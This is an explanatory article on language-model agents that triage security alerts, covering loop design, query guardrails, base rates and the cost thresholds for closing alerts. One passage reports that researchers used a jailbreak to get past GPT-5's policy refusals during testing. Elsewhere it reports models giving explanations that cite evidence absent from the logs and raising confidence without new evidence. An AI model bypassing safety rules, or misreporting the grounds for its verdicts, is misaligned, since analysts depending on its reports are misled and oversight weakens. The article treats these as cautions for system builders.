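# Language-model agents that triage security alerts by summarising, deciding and re-investigating

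## Security alerts and the work of triage

Alert triage is the initial decision to dismiss a warning from detection tools as harmless or escalate it to someone who will investigate further. In large organisations, this is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks. A SOC usually receives far more alerts than it can read. Most are harmless, but occasionally one is caused by an intruder who is already inside the network.

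Some teams now give part of this work to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One model step gathers evidence from the organisation's records, a second summarises it, and a third returns a verdict or sends the case back for more data. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs used some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The decision to close an alert needs the most care, because often nobody looks at a closed alert again.

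### From log to alert

Computers keep logs, which are time-stamped records of events such as a user logging in or a program starting. A detection rule describes a pattern, and software raises an alert whenever a new record matches it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, reproduce a typical rule in Sigma, an open format for writing them. The rule matches when certutil, a program that comes with Windows, runs with the option that encodes a file as plain text. Thieves can use that option to disguise the data they are stealing, but an administrator may also have an ordinary reason to encode a file. According to the rule's notes, some of its alerts will be false.

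Suricata, a free network intrusion detection system from a non-profit foundation, inspects traffic as it passes and raises an alert when something matches one of its rules. According to Suricata's *Rules Format*, each rule has an action (what to do on a match), a header (the protocol, addresses, ports and direction of the traffic) and options that narrow the match further. Such an alert gives an analyst a fair amount of information, sometimes including the particular software flaw that an attacker tried to exploit. Detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it give much less. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built the experiment in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* around an alert of this second kind, whose entire message was "Suspicious behaviour".

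Logs and alerts from all these sources flow into a security information and event management system (SIEM). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data, which staff search with a query language. Most investigation, by a person or a model, consists of running these searches and reading the results.

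### One alert, from rule to analyst

Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure from the same Source Address* is a rule for detecting password guessing on Windows computers. It counts failed logins from each source address to each target computer in 60-second windows and fires when a count reaches 100. It ignores failures with a few error codes that usually come from misconfigured systems. The alert lists the computer, the source address, the time window, the account names attempted, and the error codes.

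The alert does not show whether a login from that address succeeded a minute later, who owns the machine at that address, or whether anyone in the organisation expected the activity, so an analyst has to find these things out.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats that no rule caught. For the burst of failed logins, a tier-1 analyst might search the SIEM for a successful login from the same address, look at what else that address did in the hour around the alert, and check the address against a list of the company's own machines. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it.

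*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the typical SOC has about ten full-time staff and that 79% of those surveyed run around the clock, so only a few people are likely to be on shift at any one time.

### Attack, misfire or benign trigger

Suppose first that the failed logins are what they look like, which is the case the rule exists for. Someone is guessing passwords, and eventually one works and lets them in.

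Or the rule may have misfired. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst describes a customer whose shop apparently sold drop tables, a kind of folding furniture. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands such as "drop table" into a website's input, because the rule matched only the words. The failed-login rule could also misfire if, say, a faulty log collector recorded one failed login a hundred times.

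In interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts most often attributed false positives to *benign triggers*, in which a rule matches what its author intended but the activity is legitimate. For example, a scheduled job may still be using a password that expired overnight, or the company may have hired a tester to attack its own systems. One analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, and the interviews suggested that most of those were benign triggers. Better rules would not remove them, since the rules already work as intended.

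The best count of these cases comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They worked with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, and sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them, about 0.01%. At least 49% were benign triggers. Another 27% came from failed attacks, mostly automated scans, with some password guessing. They could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. The exact shares will not apply to a bank, because the data cover only network alerts from one SOC with an unusually open network. I still expect the broad pattern to hold elsewhere, since it agrees with what Alahmadi and colleagues heard from analysts at seven other SOCs.

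Identifying the benign triggers took local knowledge. Two of the SOC's analysts went through the alerts category by category with the researchers, listing addresses for which certain alerts were safe to ignore and asking users and administrators questions. Some of the facts they needed were not in any log. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had never documented. An analyst or a model could read every record about that address and still misjudge it. A benign trigger is safe to dismiss only after someone has checked the local context, which sometimes means asking a person.

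### Measuring triage decisions

Researchers score triage systems by comparing their decisions with the true cause of each alert. The invented counts below are for a system that handles 1,000 alerts.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real attacks that the system escalates, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-negative rate* is the share it misses, here 10 of 50, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 40 of 100, or 40%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.53. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

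The *base rate* is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, which is 5% in the table. The *share of alerts sent to analysts*, here 10%, measures how much work the system leaves for people. This system makes the right decision 93% of the time, but accuracy alone is a poor guide because a system that dismissed every alert would be right 95% of the time and miss every attack.

Base rates differ greatly between tests and working SOCs. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, test their systems on 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones, a base rate of 18%. At the supercomputing centre it was about one in 13,000. Part of that gap comes from different definitions. In the test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from an attacker scanning a website for weak points, and Yang and colleagues would class an unsuccessful scan as a failed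 attempt. Even so, a precision or F1 score from the test is a poor guide to the score at the centre, because both measures depend on how many harmless alerts there are for each real one.

### Alert fatigue

Analysts who spend their days closing harmless alerts begin to miss harmful ones. Security teams call this alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it more exactly using three measures: the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, the share that nobody gets to, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Under their definition, fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate.

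The supercomputing centre's nine-member SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. After it introduced automatic blocking, about 13,764 alerts a day still needed handling. If all nine people had done nothing else for eight hours, they could have spent about 19 seconds on each alert.

Other sources give very different volumes, and there is no standard figure. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation, with the largest near 1,000. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey that found an average of 4,330 a day, of which staff investigated 37%. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams, paid for that survey. Some of the spread probably comes from what each source counts, since a SIEM can combine several raw alerts into one alarm.

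The standard cautionary example is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's new malware detector caught the intruders' software and raised an alarm. Detection and the first stage of triage both worked, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action after the one in Bangalore escalated the alarm to it.

### What earlier automation left undone

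The easiest remedy for a noisy rule is an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from firing in a known harmless circumstance. Exclusions tend to accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 additions and 304 removals over nine years of changes to the main public collection of Sigma rules, and they estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Many are also easy to abuse. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those that name a file path just by choosing the right filename.

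A second remedy is the playbook, a set procedure for handling one type of alert. Software for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) can run a playbook without waiting for a person, for example to cut a machine off from the network or revoke a password. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured system will take such actions against legitimate users. The supercomputing centre's automatic blocker was designed to act only on high-confidence patterns, yet about two-fifths of the alerts it acted on turned out to be benign triggers.

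Scoring is gentler because it only changes the order in which people read alerts. In risk-based alerting, fixed formulas give an alert more weight if, for example, several different rules have fired on the same machine within a short time. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of five such formulas on eight sets of alerts. It averaged 0.92 on a measure that amounts to the chance of ranking a random true alert above a random false one, compared with 0.72 for sorting by the rule's own severity level. The method needs no training data and very little computation. Uetz and colleagues offer it as a baseline for language-model triage, which seems a fair test.

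Trained classifiers learn from past alerts instead of following formulas. A typical classifier takes a fixed list of an alert's features, such as its source, type and time of day, and outputs "pass" or "suppress". More elaborate systems link events across machines into a graph and score the graph.

Tsegai and colleagues argue that none of these can decide what further information to gather when the evidence in hand is not enough. Their designers fixed the procedure in advance. In the failed-login example, if the answer depends on whether the source address belongs to a hired tester, a classifier can use that fact only if somebody has already made it a feature. A playbook can run searches, but only those its author foresaw. A human analyst reads the first result and then picks the next search, and language models might take over this part of the job.

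A *language model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The *prompt* is the text a user or developer sends it, typically instructions and data. Its *context* is everything it has to work from at a given moment, including the prompt, its own earlier output and any search results. A *tool call* is model output that the surrounding software carries out as a request, such as a SIEM search. An *agent* is a model that software runs repeatedly with access to tools, so each result can shape the next call.

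Given the failed logins, an agent could search for a successful login from the same address, find one, and check what that account did next, without anyone having scripted the sequence. It could also close the alert after one empty search. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models. They found that the practitioners' worry was shifting from false alarms to attacks that a team might miss by relying too much on the model.

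## How the loop works, step by step

Eilertsen and colleagues published the prompts and queries for the workflow they tested on the "Suspicious behaviour" alert. The workflow has three model steps: investigation, summary and verdict. In any one run, the same model handles all three, each in a fresh call with its own prompt. Ordinary program code runs the searches and passes the results from one step to the next.

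The researchers invented the alert, but the logs come from a public dataset containing a staged attack on a web server. The logs cover the 25 minutes before the alert and the 5 minutes after it. Suricata's network records are in a database that accepts SQL queries, and the login and system logs are plain text.

### Planning the searches

Before any model call, the code runs an *overview query* on the Suricata records. It returns the number of events, how many of them were alerts, and the most frequent alert signatures, source addresses and destination addresses.

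The investigation step receives the overview and the alert text and returns a plan, which may include up to four predefined queries and one SQL query that the model writes itself. The plan must also include a keyword search of the plain-text logs with grep, a standard tool that prints every line matching a pattern. The predefined queries can list the most common alert signatures, the addresses that triggered the most alerts, the destination machines, and the web paths involved, or filter alert messages with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns.

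Without the compulsory keyword search, a plan could consist only of SQL queries and miss hundreds of failed logins. Suricata watches network traffic, while a failed login to a service on the server usually appears in the server's own login log.

The prompt also describes what to look for: repeated login failures, attempts to exploit the website, uploaded files that would let an attacker run commands, and broad scanning. These descriptions should help a small model plan for those attacks, but none closely matches an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password.

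### Running the plan

The plan is only text until the code checks it and runs it, and most of the guardrails sit at this point.

Every SQL query covers a fixed time window. This keeps out unrelated records, but it also prevents queries from reaching an intrusion that began an hour earlier. A second round uses the same window, though Eilertsen and colleagues suggest letting later versions of the workflow change it.

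The code also parameterises the queries, which means it sends values such as times and limits to the database separately from the query text. The database then treats each value as data, even if it contains SQL commands. This prevents SQL injection, the attack behind the drop-table alarms.

A third guardrail caps each query's results at between one and five rows. The free SQL query in the paper's example sorts records by time, so it can return only the earliest five in the window, probably from about 25 minutes before the alert. Queries that count or rank records lose much less, because one row can summarise thousands of them.

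The free query must be a single SELECT, the SQL statement that reads data, and it may use only the Suricata table. The code rejects any query containing keywords that change or delete records, so a mistake by the model cannot damage the evidence. The code also validates the search patterns, because a malformed pattern would make the search fail and some well-formed ones can run for a very long time.

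Finally, the code records whether each query ran, how long it took and how many rows came back, and saves the results for the later steps.

All this makes the queries safe to run, but a query can still be pointless. A search for a misspelt username would pass every check and return no results.

### From summary to verdict

The summary step receives the alert, the overview and the search results. Eilertsen and colleagues instruct the model to write a short account of the behaviour in the logs, never to invent data, and to give a confidence between 0 and 1. The output also lists suspicious addresses and paths, and matching techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The model generates the confidence value itself, and nothing in the workflow calibrates it against how often such summaries are right.

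The verdict step receives the summary and returns one of four outcomes:

- *Malicious*: the evidence is strong enough to call the alert a real attack.
- *Benign*: the evidence is strong enough to call it a false positive.
- *Uncertain*: the evidence settles nothing, and no clear lead remains.
- *Requires further investigation*: more data might settle the case.

The first three verdicts end the loop. The fourth returns the case to the investigation step, which also receives the verdict step's output and can use it to plan how to find the missing information. Eilertsen and colleagues allow two rounds to keep the experiment simple.

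In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
overview = run_overview_query(window)
evidence = []
feedback = none

for round in 1 to 2:
    plan = investigate(alert, overview, feedback)

    for query in plan:
        if passes_guardrails(query):
            evidence.add(run(query, window, row_limit))
        else:
            evidence.add("query rejected: " + query)

    summary = summarise(alert, overview, evidence)
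    verdict = decide(summary)
    save(round, plan, evidence, summary, verdict)

    if verdict is malicious, benign or uncertain:
        return verdict
    feedback = verdict

return uncertain
```

The paper doesn't specify whether the second summary still includes the first round's evidence, whether the summary step is told that a query failed, or what happens to a case that is unresolved after two rounds. The pseudocode uses the cautious option for each. If a builder discards the first round's evidence, for example, the second verdict could be based on less evidence than the first.

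The most important line is `decide(summary)`. Eilertsen and colleagues state that the summary is the verdict step's only source of information, so the step receives no raw records. If a search finds one successful login among hundreds of failures and the summary omits it, the decision is made as if that login had never happened. The return path offers little protection, because the verdict step can request further investigation only of gaps that show in the summary.

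The summary can also determine the verdict before the verdict step. In one run, the summary step wrote that the verdict should be malicious. That happened to be correct, but an equally firm summary in favour of a benign verdict could lead to a missed attack, and the verdict step would have nothing to check the summary against.

### The 286 failed logins

The paper's worked example shows how much the evidence shrinks on the way to a decision.

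| Step | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Overview query | 30 minutes of Suricata records | Event and alert counts; most frequent signatures and addresses |
| Investigation | Alert text and overview | Queries for top signatures, sources and targets and for a timeline; a pattern covering passwords, uploads and admin pages; one free SQL query; a keyword search |
| Execution | The plan | Matching rows and log lines, with counts |
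| Summary | Alert, overview and results | 286 failed logins for user "daryl" from 127.0.0.1; repeated requests for a login page; malformed web requests; confidence of 0.9 in credential abuse and 0.5 in scanning |
| Verdict | The summary | Malicious, with confidence 0.9; advice to reset daryl's password and require a second login factor |

The verdict is correct, since the logs come from the staged attack, but the evidence is weaker than a confidence of 0.9 suggests. A computer uses the address 127.0.0.1 for itself, so this line of the summary does not show where the attempts began. A website on the server may have been passing an outsider's guesses to a local service, but a scheduled job with an expired password could leave much the same trace. The timing of the attempts or a list of who requested the login page might distinguish the two, but the summary includes neither.

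It also doesn't mention whether any login succeeded, at least in the shortened form that the paper prints. The figure for scanning is also odd, because it rises from 0.5 in the summary to 0.7 in the verdict while the explanation stays the same word for word. If the two outputs come from the same run, the verdict step raised the confidence without new evidence.

### Fixed or free searches

Other teams have built similar loops with different choices at almost every point, starting with who writes the searches.

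Tsegai and colleagues' systems choose among a few fixed operations, such as fetching alerts by rule and computer, searching for an address or username, and counting alerts over time. The model fills in the details but does not write SQL. Fixed operations are easy to secure and make runs comparable, but like a playbook, they allow only the searches that the designer foresaw.

Elastic, the software company behind the failed-login rule, uses ordinary queries to fetch information that its investigating agent will predictably need before the agent starts. The queries collect the detection engineers' instructions for the rule, details about the user from the personnel system, and analysts' reasons for closing past cases from the same rule. Elastic reports that this is faster and cheaper than having an agent run the queries. The results also give the agent some of the local knowledge needed to recognise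 benign triggers. The agent can still write further queries.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gives models the most freedom to search. It tests eleven models on 25 security incidents, giving each model a command line and permission to install tools. Wrong commands were among the main causes of failure for ten of the eleven, including the two best, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

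A query that looks in the wrong place may return an empty result rather than an error message, which would at least show that something went wrong. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a case from the company's own alert investigations in which one agent used the wrong field name and failed to find the process it was looking for. Another check caught the mistake. Without such a check, the empty result could easily have been taken as evidence that nothing had happened.

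A mixed plan like the one in the running example seems the best default. Fixed queries cover what nearly every case needs, and the free query covers the rest. If a free query keeps proving useful, engineers can add it to the fixed set.

### Summaries or raw records

A summary step requires an extra call and can lose evidence, so it needs to improve results enough to justify including it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tests this by running the same agent with and without the step. The scores below show the average share of questions per incident that GPT-5 answered correctly.

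| Type of incident | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Memory forensics | 76.3% | 64.9% |
| Network forensics | 88.4% | 82.1% |
| Malware analysis | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Other | 80.5% | 81.0% |

The summary helped with memory images and network captures, where tools produce very long output. It made almost no difference on short inputs such as emails and code snippets. Each row covers only four to eight incidents, so the small gaps in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Older models needed the summary more. Without it, GPT-4o failed to complete 11 of the 25 incidents because the results overflowed its context.

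How an evidence file is arranged may matter more than how short it is. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 evidence from 96 stretches of staged attacks and asked how far each attack had got. The model was right 27% of the time with uncompressed logs from several sources, and 29% when the evidence was compressed into a flat list. Grouping related events from different sources within the same compressed evidence raised accuracy to 50%. Every item also had a reference that the model could cite and a person could trace. All the cases were attacks, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could tell attacks from harmless activity.

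Another option is to write the summary after the verdict. At Elastic, the investigating agent gathers the evidence and reaches a verdict, and a separate step then writes the summary for analysts. An omission in the summary can still mislead analysts, but it cannot affect the model's verdict.

Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a loop in which a Director agent asks questions, Expert agents search for answers and a Critic agent reviews their findings. The Critic starts from a summary report but can open the search and the raw result behind any finding. In one case, an Expert judged that a process was handling credentials securely, but the Critic looked at the underlying evidence and found a credential exposed in a command line.

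Errors like that were not rare. Slack reports that about 26% of the 170,000 findings the Critic reviewed scored below "plausible", meaning that the evidence was poor, missing or misread. The Critic is itself a model, so the figure is only a rough guide to the true error rate. Even so, a verdict step given only the Experts' findings would have had no way to spot the bad ones.

A team can also skip the summary and send a small sample of records straight to the verdict step, as Canale (2026) does in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* with up to 25 events per alert. This avoids summarising errors, but the verdict then depends on which events the code picks.

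### Two, three or four labels

Tsegai and colleagues use only two labels, "escalate" and "dismiss", so every alert ends in a clear decision and scoring is simple. But doubtful alerts must also get one of these labels, and the model may choose "dismiss".

A third label, "uncertain", lets the agent mark alerts it is unsure about. This is safe as long as a person reviews those alerts, but then it saves that person little work. In the test by Eilertsen and colleagues, GPT-5-mini labelled every harmless run uncertain. The fourth label separates cases that another search might settle from cases that the available logs cannot settle, but it adds further rounds.

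How a SOC handles an alert after labelling it matters as much as the label. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" but groups them with false positives as "non-actionable". A SOC that closed every non-actionable alert would therefore close some because it lacked the evidence to judge them.

A model may misuse a label for insufficient evidence. Wang and colleagues tested eight models with such a label. When that label was correct, every model chose a definite answer at least half the time, and the worst did so 93% of the time. One small model also made the opposite error, calling the evidence insufficient in 42% of the cases where it was adequate. A team would have to measure both errors on its own alerts before relying on the label.

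### When to stop

A fixed limit on rounds makes the cost and delay predictable. It can also end an investigation too early, so the agent should escalate by default when it reaches the limit. A limit on searches within each round has a similar effect. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, sets such a limit and requires a proposed decision when the searches run out.

Slack sets no limit on rounds. The Director first questions all the Experts, then follows leads with one Expert at a time, and concludes when it judges that it has enough information. One of Slack's examples concerns an alert about loading a kernel module, which is code that runs at the core of the operating system. The rule had actually matched "kmod" in the name of a script that ran while a developer was installing software. The Director concluded about nine minutes after its first note, with all four Experts agreeing. The agents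 had not yet found the login that began the session or the command that started the installation. Stopping there seems reasonable, but a model can misjudge when to stop.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* found that some models continued too long and others gave up too early. Llama 3.1 8B used up all its turns on 63% of questions, often repeating the same command. GPT-4o gave up on 26%, typically after four or five failed attempts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on fewer than 2% but still ran out of turns on about 4% and 5%, respectively. Stronger models are clearly better at deciding when to stop, but even they need a hard limit on turns.

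More rounds help only if the agent can find something new in a later round. In the running example, the agent searches the same time window and data sources in every round. If the decisive record is an hour older than the alert, it falls outside that window, and running ten rounds instead of two would not help the agent find it.

### Shared or separate contexts

The simplest agent does everything in one growing context, so each decision can draw on the whole history. Slack began this way, with a single prompt of about 300 words. Some investigations were excellent, but in others the model jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success. Slack then split the work into separate model calls, each with one purpose, and found that the model questioned its evidence much more predictably when that was a separate task.

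The agents now share no message history. Slack passes information between them through three documents: the Director's journal, the Critic's scored review and a timeline of credible events. Slack's engineers argue that sharing too much information encourages confirmation bias. Consistent with this, Tsegai and colleagues found that a model reviewing its own decisions in the same context introduced more errors than it corrected.

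Asking the questions one at a time also helps. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 answered 88% of the network questions correctly this way, compared with 75% when it was given them all at once.

Because the steps are separate, anything that nobody writes down is lost to the next step, as in the running example. Tsegai and colleagues reduce that risk in AIDA with a ledger that agents can add to but never overwrite. Each agent receives the part of the ledger it needs, so the agent that challenges a decision gets the evidence without the first agent's reasoning.

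Separate agents may use more or fewer tokens, the fragments of text that models process, than a single agent. Those in CORTEX used nearly six times as many as a single agent with the same tools, according to Wei and colleagues. Elastic found that three agents used significantly fewer tokens than one agent with many skills. The results may differ because two of Elastic's three agents run no searches and work only from what they are given.

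### One model or several

Using one model throughout is cheap to set up and easy to test. For the two commercial models that Eilertsen and colleagues tried, 100 investigations cost less than $10. The worry is that the same blind spots will affect every step. For example, a model that misreads a log format when it writes the summary is unlikely to catch the error when it gives the verdict.

Slack uses an expensive model for the Director, a mid-priced one for the Critic and cheap ones for the Experts, which read the most data. The best model therefore makes the important choices without doing most of the reading. But the weakest models decide which evidence the others see first, so the arrangement depends heavily on the Critic's ability to open the raw results.

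Each extra model also needs its own testing. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, o3-mini called tools reliably only after the researchers added an instruction. GPT-5 raised policy-violation errors until they added a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety rules. A SOC should not rely on a jailbreak, and the safe plan for alerts that a model refuses to investigate is to escalate them.

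### What to record

A useful record lets someone else see why an alert was closed and repeat the work. Eilertsen and colleagues save each step's prompt and response, the model's name, the verdict and its confidence. They also count the queries planned, the queries that ran without error and the queries that returned at least one row. The last two counts distinguish failed searches from searches that found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues also keep the error message from every rejected query. If five of the six searches behind a benign verdict failed, a reviewer can see that the verdict rests on only one completed search.

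Elastic lists the queries in the report, so an analyst can rerun them. Slack requires each finding to cite the search behind it, and Canale has the model return the identifiers of the events it relied on. Citations like these make checking quick, but they cover only the evidence the model used, so an analyst still needs the full set of results to find what it missed. Keeping those results takes up storage and creates another collection of usernames, addresses and perhaps passwords that the team must protect.

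A model's written explanation is a weaker record. Wang and colleagues checked both the models' answers and the reasoning behind the correct ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the eight models they tested, only 42% of the correct answers had reliable reasoning. In one case, the model correctly concluded that an attack had reached the execution stage, but cited newly started processes as proof that the attacker's commands had run, when no such commands appeared in the logs. An auditor who read only the explanation would have missed this error, and could just as easily accept a wrong verdict.

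## What probability and cost say about closing an alert

Some limits on automatic closing follow from arithmetic alone. An invented SOC, for example, receives 10,000 alerts, 10 of them from real attacks. That base rate of one in 1,000 is about 13 times the rate at the supercomputing centre. The SOC's triage system escalates 95% of the alerts from real attacks (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The other probabilities and prices for this SOC are invented too.

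### Why nearly every dismissal is correct

On average, the system escalates 9.5 of the 10 attacks and 499.5 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Its precision is 9.5 ÷ 509, or about 2%, so analysts read more than 50 harmless alerts for every real attack. Axelsson reached a similar figure in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small network with two intrusions a day. If a detector caught both but also raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

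When attacks are rare, nearly all dismissals can be correct even if the system misses half the attacks. The first system dismisses 9,491 alerts, and 99.995% of those dismissals are correct. Tsegai and colleagues report this share as negative predictive value. Dismissing all 10,000 alerts unread would be right 99.9% of the time. A system with a recall of 0.5 would miss ten times as many attacks as the first one, and 99.95% of its dismissals would still be correct.

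This is a serious problem for a system that closes alerts, because the few wrong dismissals do nearly all the damage. Axelsson, who called it "the base-rate fallacy in reverse", did not consider it a concern. Without knowing the base rate, nobody can tell whether a product whose dismissals are 99.9% correct is any better than ignoring every alert.

### The dismissal threshold

How good the system has to be depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing an alert, *m* the cost of missing an attack, and *p* the probability that the alert comes from an attack. Escalating costs *r*. Dismissing costs *m* if there is an attack and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs *p* × *m*. The system should therefore dismiss an alert only if *p* × *m* is less than *r*, which means *p* is below *r*/*m*.

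If a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $200,000, closing an alert without review is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is below one in 10,000. An alert that is 99.9% likely to be harmless carries ten times that risk, so dismissing it costs $200 on average, compared with $20 for a review. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this rule and points out that the best decision can go against the more likely answer. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

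| Policy | Alerts escalated | Attacks missed | Correct dismissals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 10,000 | 0 | – | $200,000 |
| System with recall 0.95 | 509 | 0.5 | 99.995% | $110,000 |
| System with recall 0.5 | 504.5 | 5 | 99.95% | $1,010,000 |
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 10 | 99.9% | $2,000,000 |

The better system saves money, but its recall has little room to fall. If recall dropped below about 0.905, the SOC would do better to have people read every alert, assuming it could find enough people. Removing every false alarm would save only another $10,000.

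Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different threshold, *r*/(*r* + *m*), because they count a review as a cost only when the alert is harmless. Their cost ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 0.0909. At 10,000 to one, the two formulas give almost the same threshold. In their simulation, a simple classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 missed 23,693 attacks. Calibrating its scores and lowering the cut-off to 0.0909 reduced that to 2,286, but false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

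Language models do not reliably apply such a rule on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings. They estimated how accurate a prediction had to be before each model would act on it at least half the time. This threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for several others, with no clear relation to model size. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%. When they also let it reason more, the share rose to 87%.

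Comparing *p* with *r*/*m* takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to leave it to a model. A team can also accidentally train a model to use the wrong threshold. The reward that Canale used to train a small triage model favoured closing an alert whenever the probability of an attack was below 0.4, as if a missed attack were only two and a half times as bad as a review.

### How much an empty result proves

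Estimating *p* is harder. Suppose an alert reports a burst of failed logins, and the agent searches for a successful login from the same address. The search finds nothing in 90% of harmless cases. It also finds nothing in 50% of attacks, perhaps because the intruder logged in from a different address.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(attack | empty) = P(empty | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(empty)

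Among the SOC's 10,000 alerts, the search would be empty for 5 attacks and 8,991 harmless alerts. The probability of an attack after an empty result is therefore 5 ÷ 8,996, or about one in 1,800. This is less than a halving of the original one in 1,000, and it is still more than five times too high to dismiss the alert.

Four empty results of the same strength would bring the probability down to about one in 10,500, just below the threshold, but only if the searches were independent. In practice, an agent often repeats a search with small changes. Suppose that once the first search is empty, each variation is also empty in 95% of attacks and 98% of harmless cases. After the first search and three variations, the probability is still about one in 2,000. An agent that counted all four as independent would close the alert at five times the acceptable risk. Elkan describes the same fault in classifiers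 that treat related clues as independent. These classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme, although they often still rank cases correctly.

A broken search provides even less evidence. The Slack agent that used the wrong field name would have found nothing whether or not the process was there, so its empty result should not have changed the probability. Tsegai and colleagues point out that an empty result is evidence only about the thing searched for. In their investigation records, models dismissed attacks much more often after empty searches.

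Positive evidence of a harmless cause can lower the probability of an attack much more. Suppose the company's register lists the source address as an approved scanner in 20% of harmless cases and in 0.2% of attacks, those in which an intruder has taken over the scanner. Finding that entry lowers the probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, well below the threshold.

### Errors across the steps

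A recall of 0.95 is also hard to reach when several steps must all succeed. Suppose the investigation step finds the decisive evidence in 95% of attacks, the summary step keeps that evidence in 90% of those cases, and the verdict step recognises it in 95% of the cases where the summary kept it. If the system dismisses an attack whenever any step fails, its recall is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

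The SOC now misses 19% of attacks, even though each step looks good on its own. With the same false-alarm rate, the total cost is about $386,000, nearly twice the cost of having people read every alert. Three equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 97% of the time to reach the break-even recall of 0.905.

Multiplying the rates gives the exact recall if, as here, each rate covers only cases that passed the previous step. A team that tests the steps separately, for example by giving the verdict step perfect summaries, can multiply the rates only if the failures are independent. Recall is 0.80 if the failures never overlap, and rises to 0.90, still just below break-even, if they overlap as much as possible because the same attacks are hard for every step.

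### What another round can rescue

Another round of investigation can help only with cases that the verdict step leaves open. Suppose the first round escalates 81% of attacks, leaves 7% open and confidently dismisses the other 12%. If the second round escalates 81% of the open cases, recall rises to about 87%. If it escalates all of them, recall reaches 88%, and further rounds cannot raise it because the remaining attacks are already closed.

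Even that gain depends on what the SOC does with alerts left unresolved after the first round. If it closes them, a second round can catch attacks among them. If it sends them to an analyst, a person will review those attacks without a second round. Adding one then saves the analyst some work but creates another chance of wrongly dismissing an attack.

The 12% matter most in either design. At $200,000 each, 1.2 missed attacks cost $240,000, more than reading every alert. If the verdict step left two-thirds of those cases open and an analyst caught them, that would prevent more misses than a perfect second round.

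### When more data is worth its cost

A search is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the decision. For example, the SOC should escalate an alert at the base rate of one in 1,000. An empty login search lowers the probability to one in 1,800, and finding a successful login raises it to about one in 200. The SOC should escalate in both cases, so on its own the search provides only some context for the analyst.

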